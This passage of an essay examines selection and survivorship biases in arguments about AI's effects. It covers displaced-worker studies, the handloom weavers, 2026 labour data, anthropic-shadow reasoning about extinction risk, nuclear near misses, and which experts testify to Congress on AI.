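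The sample also leaves some people out. About 20% of the long-serving workers who left a firm never had earnings in Pennsylvania again. Some were unemployed, but others had retired, moved to another state or started working for themselves. Jacobson and colleagues included only people with some pay in every calendar year, because counting everyone else as earning nothing would probably have overstated the loss. To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose the 80% whom researchers can observe lost 25% of their pay. The average loss for everyone would be 20% if the missing workers lost nothing, and 40% if they never earned again.

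In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter later showed how much such an exclusion can change a result. They studied men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979, matching the Pennsylvania records to federal death records up to 2006. The death records covered the whole country, so workers who moved away were still counted.

In the year after a mass layoff, these men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less on average. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age showed little long-run effect.

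Sullivan and von Wachter then restricted the sample to men who had some earnings from work in the state in every year from 1980 to 1986. This reduced the estimated effect on deaths from 1987 onwards by roughly a third, from 10–15% to 7–9%.

Firms may have chosen to dismiss their least healthy workers. To check for this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, counting the workers who stayed as well as those who left, and found consistent results. They also excluded anyone who died in the year of the layoff, because a man who died while employed would have looked like one who had lost his job. Excluding these deaths probably made their estimate too low, since the risk of death was highest soon after the job loss.

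Average death rates would have hidden this. Sullivan and von Wachter cite work by the economist Christopher Ruhm showing that a country's overall death rate tends to fall during recessions. They suggest that the typical worker gets more free time in a downturn without losing much lifetime income, whereas a long-serving worker who loses a job loses a lot of income, and the loss lasts.

The Pennsylvania figures can mislead too, by overstating the harm of losing a job. The workers had been in their jobs for at least six years, and many lost them during a severe recession. Pay recovered within three to five years for workers who left healthier firms. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, repeated the pay study in Connecticut and found a loss of up to 15% after six years. Swedish men died at higher rates for up to four years after their workplace closed,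 but researchers in Finland found no such effect. European workers usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job, which may explain part of the difference from Pennsylvania.

None of these studies separates jobs lost to machines from jobs lost to recession or foreign competition. They show what can happen to people who lose a long-held job, whatever the cause, but not how many people will lose such jobs to AI. Applying the 25% loss to everyone whose work AI changes would greatly exaggerate the harm.

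### The handloom weavers and Engels' pause

Optimists and pessimists about AI both cite Britain's industrialisation, whose best-known losers were the cotton handloom weavers. The usual estimates put their number at about 240,000 in the 1820s and little more than 40,000 by 1850. Their weekly earnings fell from over 20 shillings around 1805 to about 6 shillings in the early 1830s.

The power loom caused only part of this. Earnings had already fallen by more than half by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and newcomers, including Irish immigrants and soldiers discharged after the Napoleonic Wars, had crowded into the trade. The number of power looms then grew to about 100,000 by 1833, which ended any chance of a recovery.

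In 1834 and 1835 a House of Commons committee heard evidence from weavers who had petitioned for help, many of them for a legal minimum rate of pay. Witnesses described working long days at the loom for wages that no longer fed and clothed their families. Parliament did not set a minimum, and a royal commission that reported in 1841 also advised against one.

This testimony is valuable because the losers themselves gave it, but the committee did not hear from a representative sample of the weavers of 1805. Its witnesses were mostly still in the trade thirty years later, and their communities were organised enough to petition. Weavers who had moved to better-paid work had no reason to appear, and those who had died or emigrated could not. Leaving out the first group exaggerates the weavers' losses, while leaving out those who died in poverty understates them. The evidence shows how badly those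 who stayed had fared, but not what share of all weavers ended up like them. The national census did not systematically record names until 1841, so nobody can now trace the weavers of 1805 as Feigenbaum and Gross traced the telephone operators.

A separate dispute concerns British workers as a whole. In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described Manchester's slums in the 1840s. In Allen's account, new technology raised the demand for capital, and profits rose at the expense of wages until investment caught up, after which wages grew along with output. People who fear that the owners of AI will take most of its gains often cite this period.

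The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), published in May, draws on other scholarship to argue against using the pause as a guide to AI. Its main points are these:

- The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment was generally modest.
- The mix of occupations changed slowly until the 1850s, and after that only about as fast as it does today.
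- Wages grew slowly during the pause, but no more slowly than in the previous fifty years. Productivity was also growing slowly, because steam power took decades to spread. All the steam engines in Britain in 1830 had about as much power as 1,000 modern cars.
- War and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive, which held back living standards without any help from machines.

The article also quotes the historian Nicholas Crafts, who wrote that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for technology that raises productivity while cutting labour's share of income. The demographer Tony Wrigley thought it remarkable that workers' purchasing power grew at all, given how fast the population was rising.

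Part of the disagreement comes from how each side adjusts wages for inflation. Historians usually divide wages by the price of what workers bought, much of which was food. Wages grew faster when divided by the price of what British firms produced. Suppose a weekly wage and food prices both rise by 10%, while the price of the goods that workers make falls by 10%. The worker can buy no more food than before, but the wage has risen by 22% compared with the price of those goods. The faster growth on the second measure suggests that employers were not keeping all the gains, which counts against Engels's view that profits came from exploitation, but it doesn't mean that workers could buy more.

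The Economist makes a good case that a stagnation caused partly by wars and grain tariffs cannot predict what AI will do to wages. But its evidence on jobs is national totals, which could hardly have revealed the weavers' losses. Between 1760 and 1860 the number of people in work grew by 7.5 million, about thirty times the number of cotton handloom weavers at their peak, so the total could have grown almost as much even if every weaver had been ruined.

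The article concludes more broadly that new technology has never spread fast enough to cause mass unemployment for long. The totals support this conclusion, which counts against a forecast of mass unemployment based on history alone. The article also warns that further advances in AI could make current data, and forecasts based on them, obsolete.

### What the long-run gains settle

Optimists can reply, with good reason, that industrialisation made later generations far richer, healthier and longer-lived, and that most people alive today descend from people who shared in those gains. Even growth of 1.5% a year more than quadruples income per person in a century. If Parliament had stopped the power loom to protect the weavers, and governments had done the same for every threatened trade since, nearly everyone would now be poorer.

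This is right, and it refutes the claim that machines have left most people without work or made them poorer in the long run. It is also a strong argument against banning a useful technology simply because some workers will lose by it. The losses of a small group, such as the telephone operators, do not outweigh large gains for everyone else when judging whether the change was worthwhile overall.

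We learn little from the reply about the workers who lived through the transition. A weaver who was 30 in 1805 was 65 by 1840, when wages in general had barely started to grow. Even if his grandchildren prospered, that didn't restore his income. A worker who asks what AI will do to her career is asking about the next ten or twenty years, and she can't learn that from a comparison between 1800 and 2000.

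The point about ancestry is also weaker than it looks. Seven generations back, a person has up to 128 ancestors, so most people of British descent probably have some who did well from industrialisation and others who did badly. We cannot tell from their own prosperity which ancestors gained. Families that died out have no descendants to mention them.

Large gains mean that the winners could have compensated the losers and still come out ahead. Economists call this the Kaldor–Hicks test, and a change can pass it even if nobody pays compensation. Anyone who uses the long-run record to reassure workers about AI therefore needs to explain who would compensate them and how. Otherwise, the record supports only the narrower claim that their society will probably be better off eventually if AI's benefits spread as those of earlier technologies did.

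### AI and jobs in late 2026

American employment totals show no sign of mass job losses from AI so far. In August 2026, unemployment was 4.1% and employers added 162,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The economist Noah Smith pointed out in September that the employment rate for people of prime working age was close to a record high (*AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, 2026). Even software developers had become a larger share of the workforce, although AI now does much of their work.

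*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

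The 19% figure measures a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean one in five young workers lost a job. If employment in less exposed work had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean employment in exposed work had fallen by about 11%. Employment could also have fallen without any dismissals, if firms stopped replacing junior staff who left or were promoted.

AI may not have caused all of these declines. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the spread of remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners. With additional controls for such factors, the declines do not become notable until 2024, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. That timing fits AI better than it fits the rise in interest rates, but it also means the clear evidence covers only a short period.

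Survivorship could affect these figures too. The charts SIEPR reproduces from the 2025 version of the study cover only firms that used the same payroll company for five years, so they leave out firms that closed and new firms. The figures overstate the problem if start-ups hire many young people to work with AI, and understate it if the firms that closed had shed the most junior staff.

Brynjolfsson now thinks a "job apocalypse" is unlikely. He told the Washington Post in August that he expects faster productivity growth by 2030 and unemployment within its historical range, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). In the same interview, he called the effects on entry-level work "real, persistent and widening" and urged governments to act, for instance by changing taxes that favour machines over workers.

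This reassurance is much better than one based on a list of past panics, because Brynjolfsson relies on current records that cover losers as well as winners, and he says which group is doing badly. Still, a normal unemployment rate in 2030 would not show that today's young workers had recovered. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it. It leaves out a graduate who gives up and returns to university, and it treats a graduate who settles for a much worse job as employed.

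The same standard applies to alarming predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The totals do not yet point to unemployment on that scale, although the five years are not up. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, Matt Robinson compares such warnings with older ones that proved wrong. His main example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. AI tools did spread through medical imaging, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

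Robinson's explanation is that most jobs combine several tasks, and AI can take over one without replacing the worker. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. This explanation is more useful than the example alone, because radiology is an occupation that survived. Connecting local calls was most of a telephone operator's job, and that occupation largely disappeared.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years because their workplace closed or moved, their position was abolished or there was too little work. That was 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 66% of them had work again, about the same share as two years earlier. The published reasons for job loss do not separate AI from other causes.

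The survey's pay figures cover only survivors. Among people who had gone from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. That share leaves out the third of all displaced workers who had no job. It also leaves out about 300,000 of the 1.9 million people who had lost full-time jobs and found work again, because they were no longer in full-time employment. If full-time workers found new jobs at the same rate as other displaced workers, only about 27% of those who lost a full-time job were back in one at their old pay or better.

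A survey of displaced workers also misses people who never got a first job. When telephone exchanges switched to dialling, the operators already working there were harmed most, and later cohorts found other work. So far AI seems to be doing the reverse, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and fewer beginners getting hired. The Economic Policy Institute's *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026) describes a labour market with low unemployment but weak hiring, in which people with jobs are holding on to them while new entrants struggle to find one. To measure the harm to new entrants, researchers would need to follow everyone who finished school or university in a given year, including those whom nobody hired.

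## Deciding what a record without catastrophe can show

Researchers with good enough records can usually find displaced workers, or at least count them, but nobody would be left to count the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone. This matters for another common reassurance, that humanity will probably survive AI because it has survived every danger so far, from ice ages to the Cold War. Anyone able to make this argument must belong to a species that has survived, however dangerous its past was.

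The problem is an observation selection effect, which is a selection effect that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this distorts estimates of risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists base those estimates on how often such events have happened, so they systematically underestimate the ones that could wipe out all observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of pasts that nobody could have lived to see. ("Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for human and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

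### How survivors' records understate a danger

Suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life. Over some long period, each has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and observers have a 10% chance of surviving one. Observers survive on all 500 planets without an eruption and on 50 of the 500 with one. So 50 of the 550 planets that still have observers, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their record. The true chance was 1 in 2, so anyone who estimated the risk from these records would understate it by a factor of 5.5.

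Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, derives the general formula from Bayes' theorem. Let P be the probability of the catastrophe and Q the probability that observers survive it. A planet has survivors if there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or if there was one and observers lived through it, which has probability PQ. The share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is therefore:

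PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing P by this share gives (1 − P + PQ) / Q, the factor by which the record understates the risk. The factor is 1 when everyone survives and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. It is also larger for rarer events. With Q still at 0.1, a catastrophe with a 1% chance gives a factor of 9.9. This is the general formula for bias again, with survival as the condition for being observed.

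Ćirković's example is the eruption of Toba, on Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. According to one disputed hypothesis, it cut the human population to about 1,000. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and his co-authors conclude in the 2010 paper that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

### Whether survivors should correct for it

Nobody disputes that survivors' records contain too few catastrophes on average, but people disagree about whether survivors should therefore put the risk higher than their own record suggests. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that this conclusion does not follow, because survival is itself evidence that the danger was low.

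The disagreement is easier to see with a second kind of planet. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 safer ones, each with a 10% chance. Observers on either kind have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption.

| What happened | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, observers survived | 50 | 10 |
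| Eruption, observers died | 450 | 90 |

A survivor who finds no eruption in her planet's past can put the odds that she lives on a safer planet at 9 to 5. An astronomer watching from far away would give the same odds for any planet without an eruption. If there was one eruption, both would put the odds that the planet is dangerous at 5 to 1. The eruptions could not have killed the astronomer, so survivorship bias cannot affect his estimate. The survivor's estimate matches his, so hers needs no correction.

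The shadow argument goes wrong because it leaves out half of her evidence, which is that safer planets outnumber dangerous ones by 910 to 550 among those with survivors. It uses only the fact that 99% of the safer planets with survivors and 91% of the dangerous ones have a clean record, which on its own is very weak evidence that her planet is safer. Combining the two facts restores the odds of 9 to 5. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is.

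The same holds for long records with several catastrophes. Suppose observers find nine eruptions in 99 periods, a rate of 1 in 11. Their chance of surviving all nine was one in a billion, whether the true chance of an eruption per period was 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. Their survival is therefore not evidence for one rate over the other, but the number of eruptions is strong evidence for 1 in 11. Someone who already knew that the chance was 1 in 2 should expect survivors to find a rate of about 1 in 11, but it is a mistake to infer a chance of 1 in 2 from such a record.

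Toby Crisford had made much the same case in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined a planet where a catastrophe kills nobody but may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but once they know how many catastrophes there were, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky. Defenders of anthropic shadow therefore have to explain why the reasoning should change when a catastrophe may kill the observers instead of changing the sky.

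Crisford argued that people's survival can be evidence about a risk, even though they could never have observed their own absence. Jonas Moss had defended a version of the opposite view in the comments on Crisford's post, and Crisford replied with a game of Russian roulette using two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If surviving gave her no evidence about which gun she held, she would have no reason to prefer keeping it for the second round. But players who switch must face the dangerous gun once and survive both rounds about one time in 1,000, while players who keep the same gun survive both about half the time. Moss later withdrew his argument.

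Will Howard raised a similar objection in a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024). He described a game in which players who draw a red ball from a jar are out, so everyone still playing has seen only green balls. He argued that these players would be too confident about the next draw. But when he simulated the game, he found that ordinary Bayesian reasoning served them best, because more players survive when the jar holds few red balls.

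The correction is right when someone deliberately picks survivors. Thomas gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their lack of fatal heart attacks is no evidence for the diet, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, the evidence would be strong. Elton, Gruber and Blake chose their mutual funds in advance for the same reason. An alien who surveyed only inhabited planets to learn how often planets have eruptions would need the factor of 5.5. But people estimating the risk on their own planet did not pick it from a list of survivors.

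Crisford also worked out one way to keep the shadow. Suppose there are very many inhabited planets, and each person reasons as if drawn at random from only the observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some planets were bound to get this far, so reaching this stage is no longer evidence of low risk. But it is hard to say what "the same stage" means for aliens. It could be measured by the age of the planet, the age of life on it, or the time since its inhabitants began to speak. In the discussion that Rose opened, Lukas Finnveden and a commenter called Trammell compared the two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence. They agreed that neither produces the original shadow without an unusual choice of this kind, which they had not seen anyone defend.

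Thomas concedes that part of his argument depends on a disputed question about when a person's confidence should match the known chances. But his critics need a rule that makes survival uninformative about risk for a planet but informative for a player of Russian roulette, and they have not yet offered a convincing one. Someone judging a reassurance should therefore not multiply the historical rate by 5.5, or by any other factor, merely because people killed in a catastrophe can't report it.

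This also weakens some alarming arguments. Turchin (2022) argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that if the shadow is real, a planet-sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, and unexpectedly small human actions could set it off. If there is no shadow, that conclusion needs separate evidence about how fragile the climate is.

### How low a clean record can push the risk

Even if survivors can take their record at face value, a record without catastrophes only puts an upper limit on the risk. If the risk were above that limit, so long a run without disaster would be too unlikely to believe. The record can't show that the risk is zero, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should conclude that heads is rare, but can't conclude that it is impossible.

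Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk is constant at a rate of μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they rule out any higher rate with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, which gives a lower but less certain limit. If the count starts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

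Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then tested whether an observation selection effect could have distorted these figures. A species may need a very long time to develop science, so only species with long histories would ever ask the question. If so, a dangerous world could still contain a few scientists whose species had survived for a long time by luck. The researchers modelled the change from early humans to scientific observers in four ways: as a single chance event, an event that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, and a fixed waiting time.

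In the first model, even extremely slow development raised the stricter limit by a factor of only about 1.2. This is because if extinction were frequent, the few species that became observers would mostly have done so unusually fast, and they would look back on a shorter history than humans do. The models with rising chances or several steps gave similar results, unless their settings made early observers almost impossible.

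The fixed waiting time gave a very different result. If it always takes about 200,000 years to become an observer, every observer has at least that much history, and we can't infer the risk from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed wait implausible because the timing of human development has varied so much. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Thomas thinks the limit holds even with a fixed waiting time, because a species must still survive the wait. Even if he is wrong, the limit probably changes little.

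As with Wald's bombers, the best check on a sample of survivors is information from outside it. Other records, which depend much less on human survival, support the same conclusion. Typical mammal species die out at rates below the limit, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Surviving the Toba eruption doesn't look like an extraordinary escape either. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

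The correction doesn't change estimates of how often cosmic disasters happen very much either. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that Earth's survival alone can't rule out frequent events that sterilise whole regions of space. They instead used how late Earth formed, because if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on older planets. Their method gives a limit of one event every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas treated survival as evidence and, using the same model, obtained a limit of one every 4.5 billion years, which differs by less than a factor of two.

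None of these limits applies to a danger that earlier humans did not face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say so explicitly about nuclear weapons and climate change, and they name artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as a possible future risk that nobody should dismiss on this basis. How much a clean record can rule out depends on how long the danger has existed. The same calculation gives these limits for records of different lengths:

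| Years without the catastrophe | Highest constant annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of such a record |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 80 | 1 in 35 |
| 4 | 44%, or nearly 1 in 2 |

Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out very little. They are also no evidence that the risk is near 44%, because a risk of zero would fit them even better. An estimate for such a new danger has to come almost entirely from other evidence, such as how the technology works and what could stop a failure. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant. If AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, a record from weaker systems is even less useful for estimating the risk from stronger ones.

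The long record of human survival can't settle whether modern conditions have made disease much more dangerous. People sometimes apply it to new dangers anyway, arguing, for example, that an engineered or fast-travelling disease is nothing new because humans have always lived with disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how to examine such a claim. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to explain how modern conditions have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as the long record allows. But anyone who relies on the record needs other evidence that modern conditions have not had such an effect.

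### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Near misses leave witnesses, so people can count them even when a disaster would leave nobody alive to record it. The annual risk is the number of near misses a year multiplied by the chance that one becomes a disaster. If a near miss happens every ten years and one in twenty becomes a disaster, the risk is 1 in 200 a year. At that rate, there is a 67% chance that eighty years would pass without a disaster, so people could not have inferred the danger from the clean record alone.

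The best-known cases involve nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

The anthropic shadow hardly matters here, even for those who believe in it, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction. That makes Q 0.999, so by Ćirković's formula the record understates the risk by about 0.1% at most. Eighty years without a nuclear war are therefore real evidence, but as the table shows, they exclude only risks above about 1 in 35 a year. A risk of 1 in 50 a year fits the record fairly well and would make a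 war more likely than not within 35 years.

The long peace is also evidence about how likely the close calls were to lead to war. If there were ten, each with a 25% chance of war, the chance of getting through them all was only about 6%. At 5% each, it was about 60%. The outcome favours the lower figure by more than 10 to 1, so anyone who would have said 25% should probably lower their estimate. But even 5% each time adds up to about a 40% chance of war, which is a terrible risk. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war in 1962 implies a risk of human extinction more than four times the strictest upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined.

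Lists of near misses also have selection problems. Governments keep some incidents secret for decades, which makes the count too low. Authors who want to show how dangerous nuclear weapons are may include minor faults that several safeguards would have caught, which makes it too high. As with past warnings about technology, whoever compiles the list should decide what qualifies before looking for cases. The risk can also change after a near miss, because people respond to it. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so the risk in later years may have been different.

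Even an accurate list may reassure people who ought to be worried. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because they count near misses as successes and so feel safer. They distinguish how risky a situation feels from the risk calculated from statistics. In their experiments, near misses made people more willing to take risks.

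The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied why people are often unprepared for known hazards such as hurricanes. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. Researchers call this a resilient near miss. A vulnerable near miss is one that people see as a disaster that almost happened. An article on PreventionWeb, the UN's disaster risk website, reports that people with different experiences of near misses judge the same facts about a hazard differently. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals, reports that the reassuring interpretation is much more common.

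Petrov's decision can look like proof that human judgement is a dependable safeguard, or like evidence that the response to a false alarm depended on who was on duty that night. Which interpretation is right depends on what prevented the disaster and whether it would work again. A safeguard that engineers designed for the purpose and have tested many times is a good reason for reassurance. If the outcome depended on one person's guess, the near miss mainly shows that the danger is real.

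## Finding out how the speakers came to be heard

Most people learn about past warnings, displaced workers and near misses from experts. Before the public hears from an expert, that person has to enter the field, stay in it, be invited to speak, and be quoted. Anyone judging a reassurance can check, at each step, whether people who expect AI to go well get through more often than people who don't.

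| Step | Likely direction of the bias | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the field | Towards optimism in AI companies, towards alarm in safety research | Admissions and hiring lists, and what the expert wrote before joining |
| Staying in it | Towards the view that already prevails among colleagues | Old staff directories and conference programmes |
| Being invited | Towards the views of whoever sends the invitations | Witness lists, event programmes, and disclosures of lobbying and funding |
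| Being reported | Towards famous names and confident predictions | Full transcripts, compared with the press coverage |

The following selection effects are hypotheses to test. People who think a technology will do good are more likely to take a job building it, and people who fear it are more likely to take a job making it safe. Anyone who comes to disagree with their colleagues, in either direction, has a reason to leave. Reporters on a deadline tend to call people they have heard of, and a firm prediction makes a better headline than an admission that nobody knows.

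A researcher studying who stays in the field should start from an old list, as Elton, Gruber and Blake did with mutual funds. The programme of a 2015 AI conference, for example, names people who were active then. The researcher can find out what each of them does and thinks now, including those who left the field. Some will be hard to interview because of agreements that silence former staff.

Biases at different steps can offset each other, so the bias at one step doesn't determine the overall direction. Suppose optimists are 1.5 times as likely as pessimists to enter a field, twice as likely to stay, equally likely to be invited and half as likely to be quoted. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.5, so if opinion was evenly split at the start, 60% of the people quoted will be optimists. An estimate based only on who stayed would have been 67%, and one based only on who was quoted would have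 been 33%.

### Witnesses before the US Congress

Invitation is the easiest step to study, because Congress publishes the names of its witnesses. The political scientists Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, a study in the *American Political Science Review*, collected the affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018. The largest groups, and two of the smaller ones, were:

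| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself | 9.8% |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.4% |
| Corporations | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Non-profit organisations | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% |
| Private citizens | 2.8% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |

Corporations and trade associations together sent almost seven witnesses for every one sent by unions. The committee chair has the final say over invitations, but since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing.

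Ban and colleagues found that House committees invited more researchers, federal officials and corporations when a hearing had no specific bill attached and legislators were still learning about the subject. Once there was a bill, committees turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose members the bill might affect. If hearings on AI follow this pattern, committees will tend to hear from workers' representatives after forming a first impression of the technology from other witnesses.

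Congress may also have become worse at finding independent experts. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science and new technology. In the two House committees that had used the office most, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24%, compared with other committees.

The study also measured how analytical each witness's testimony was by counting words such as "estimate", "percent" and "cost". Officials and researchers used these words most, and private citizens and religious representatives used them least. The measure is crude. *Supporting Information for How Are Politicians Informed?* reports a correlation of 0.6 with human readers' judgements, and one of the highest-scoring statements was "Well, when you say higher costs, higher costs overall or higher costs". Still, the results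 suggest that a committee looking for analysis will pass over many people who could describe what a technology did to them.

Ban and colleagues did not record witnesses' opinions. Company witnesses can give warnings and university witnesses can give reassurance, so the figures show whom Congress heard from but not whether it heard too much optimism.

### Who has spoken to Congress about AI

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She counts ten industry participants out of sixteen in her text, but lists 21 witnesses in her appendix. There she classes eight simply as tech industry and five more as having a current or former connection to the industry. The other eight were four academics, three media representatives and a state official, and none of the 21 represented a union.

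Not all of these witnesses offered reassurance. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the first hearing that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at the second. Both had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

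Leach also shows how a claim can become more optimistic as people pass it on. She found that senators often dropped the caveats from what industry witnesses told them. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, but current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses". Anyone who quoted Blumenthal would have passed on a stronger claim than Altman had made, even if the committee had chosen its witnesses fairly.

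In late 2023 the Senate also held nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 108 attendees at the first six, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. By the end of the seventh, 13 of the 127 attendees had come from unions. That is about 10%, more than four times the unions' share of congressional witnesses since 1960, so organisers can include workers' representatives when they want to. But the mix varied by subject, and only one of the 21 people at the forum on national security came from a union.

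Consultations that are open to everyone still have a selection effect, because people decide whether to respond. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that individuals sent 74% of the responses to government consultations on AI in the United States and 36% in Australia. Researchers may then filter the responses again. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664. Most of the comments they dropped were under two pages long, and individuals had written about 80% of these short comments.

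Lobbying disclosures show some of the access that witness lists leave out. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025. Software and services companies accounted for 30% of them.

The people sending invitations may also want to hear alarm. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that every lawmaker at a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI in April 2026 aired anxieties about the technology. Members who are already worried have a reason to invite experts who share their fears.

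### Whether optimism comes mostly from people who benefit

If optimism about AI came mostly from people who gain from it, it should be common among them and rare among everyone else. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 17% and 24% of the public.

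This pattern fits the claim, but at least 20% of the experts (76% minus 56%) expected AI to benefit them without expecting it to be good for the US.

Expected benefit is also unlikely to explain the whole gap between experts and the public. It could do so only if, in both groups, roughly three quarters of the people who expect to benefit were optimistic about the country and almost nobody else was. Familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap. Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts had found it very or extremely helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Optimism could also be the cause of expected benefit rather than its result, because someone who thinks AI will be good for nearly everyone will expect to benefit too.

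The experts in the survey were themselves a selected group. McClain and colleagues found them on the programmes of 21 recent AI conferences, which would not list anyone who had left the field. Overall, 56% were optimistic, including 63% of the men and 36% of the women, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have been optimistic, which is still almost three times the public's figure.

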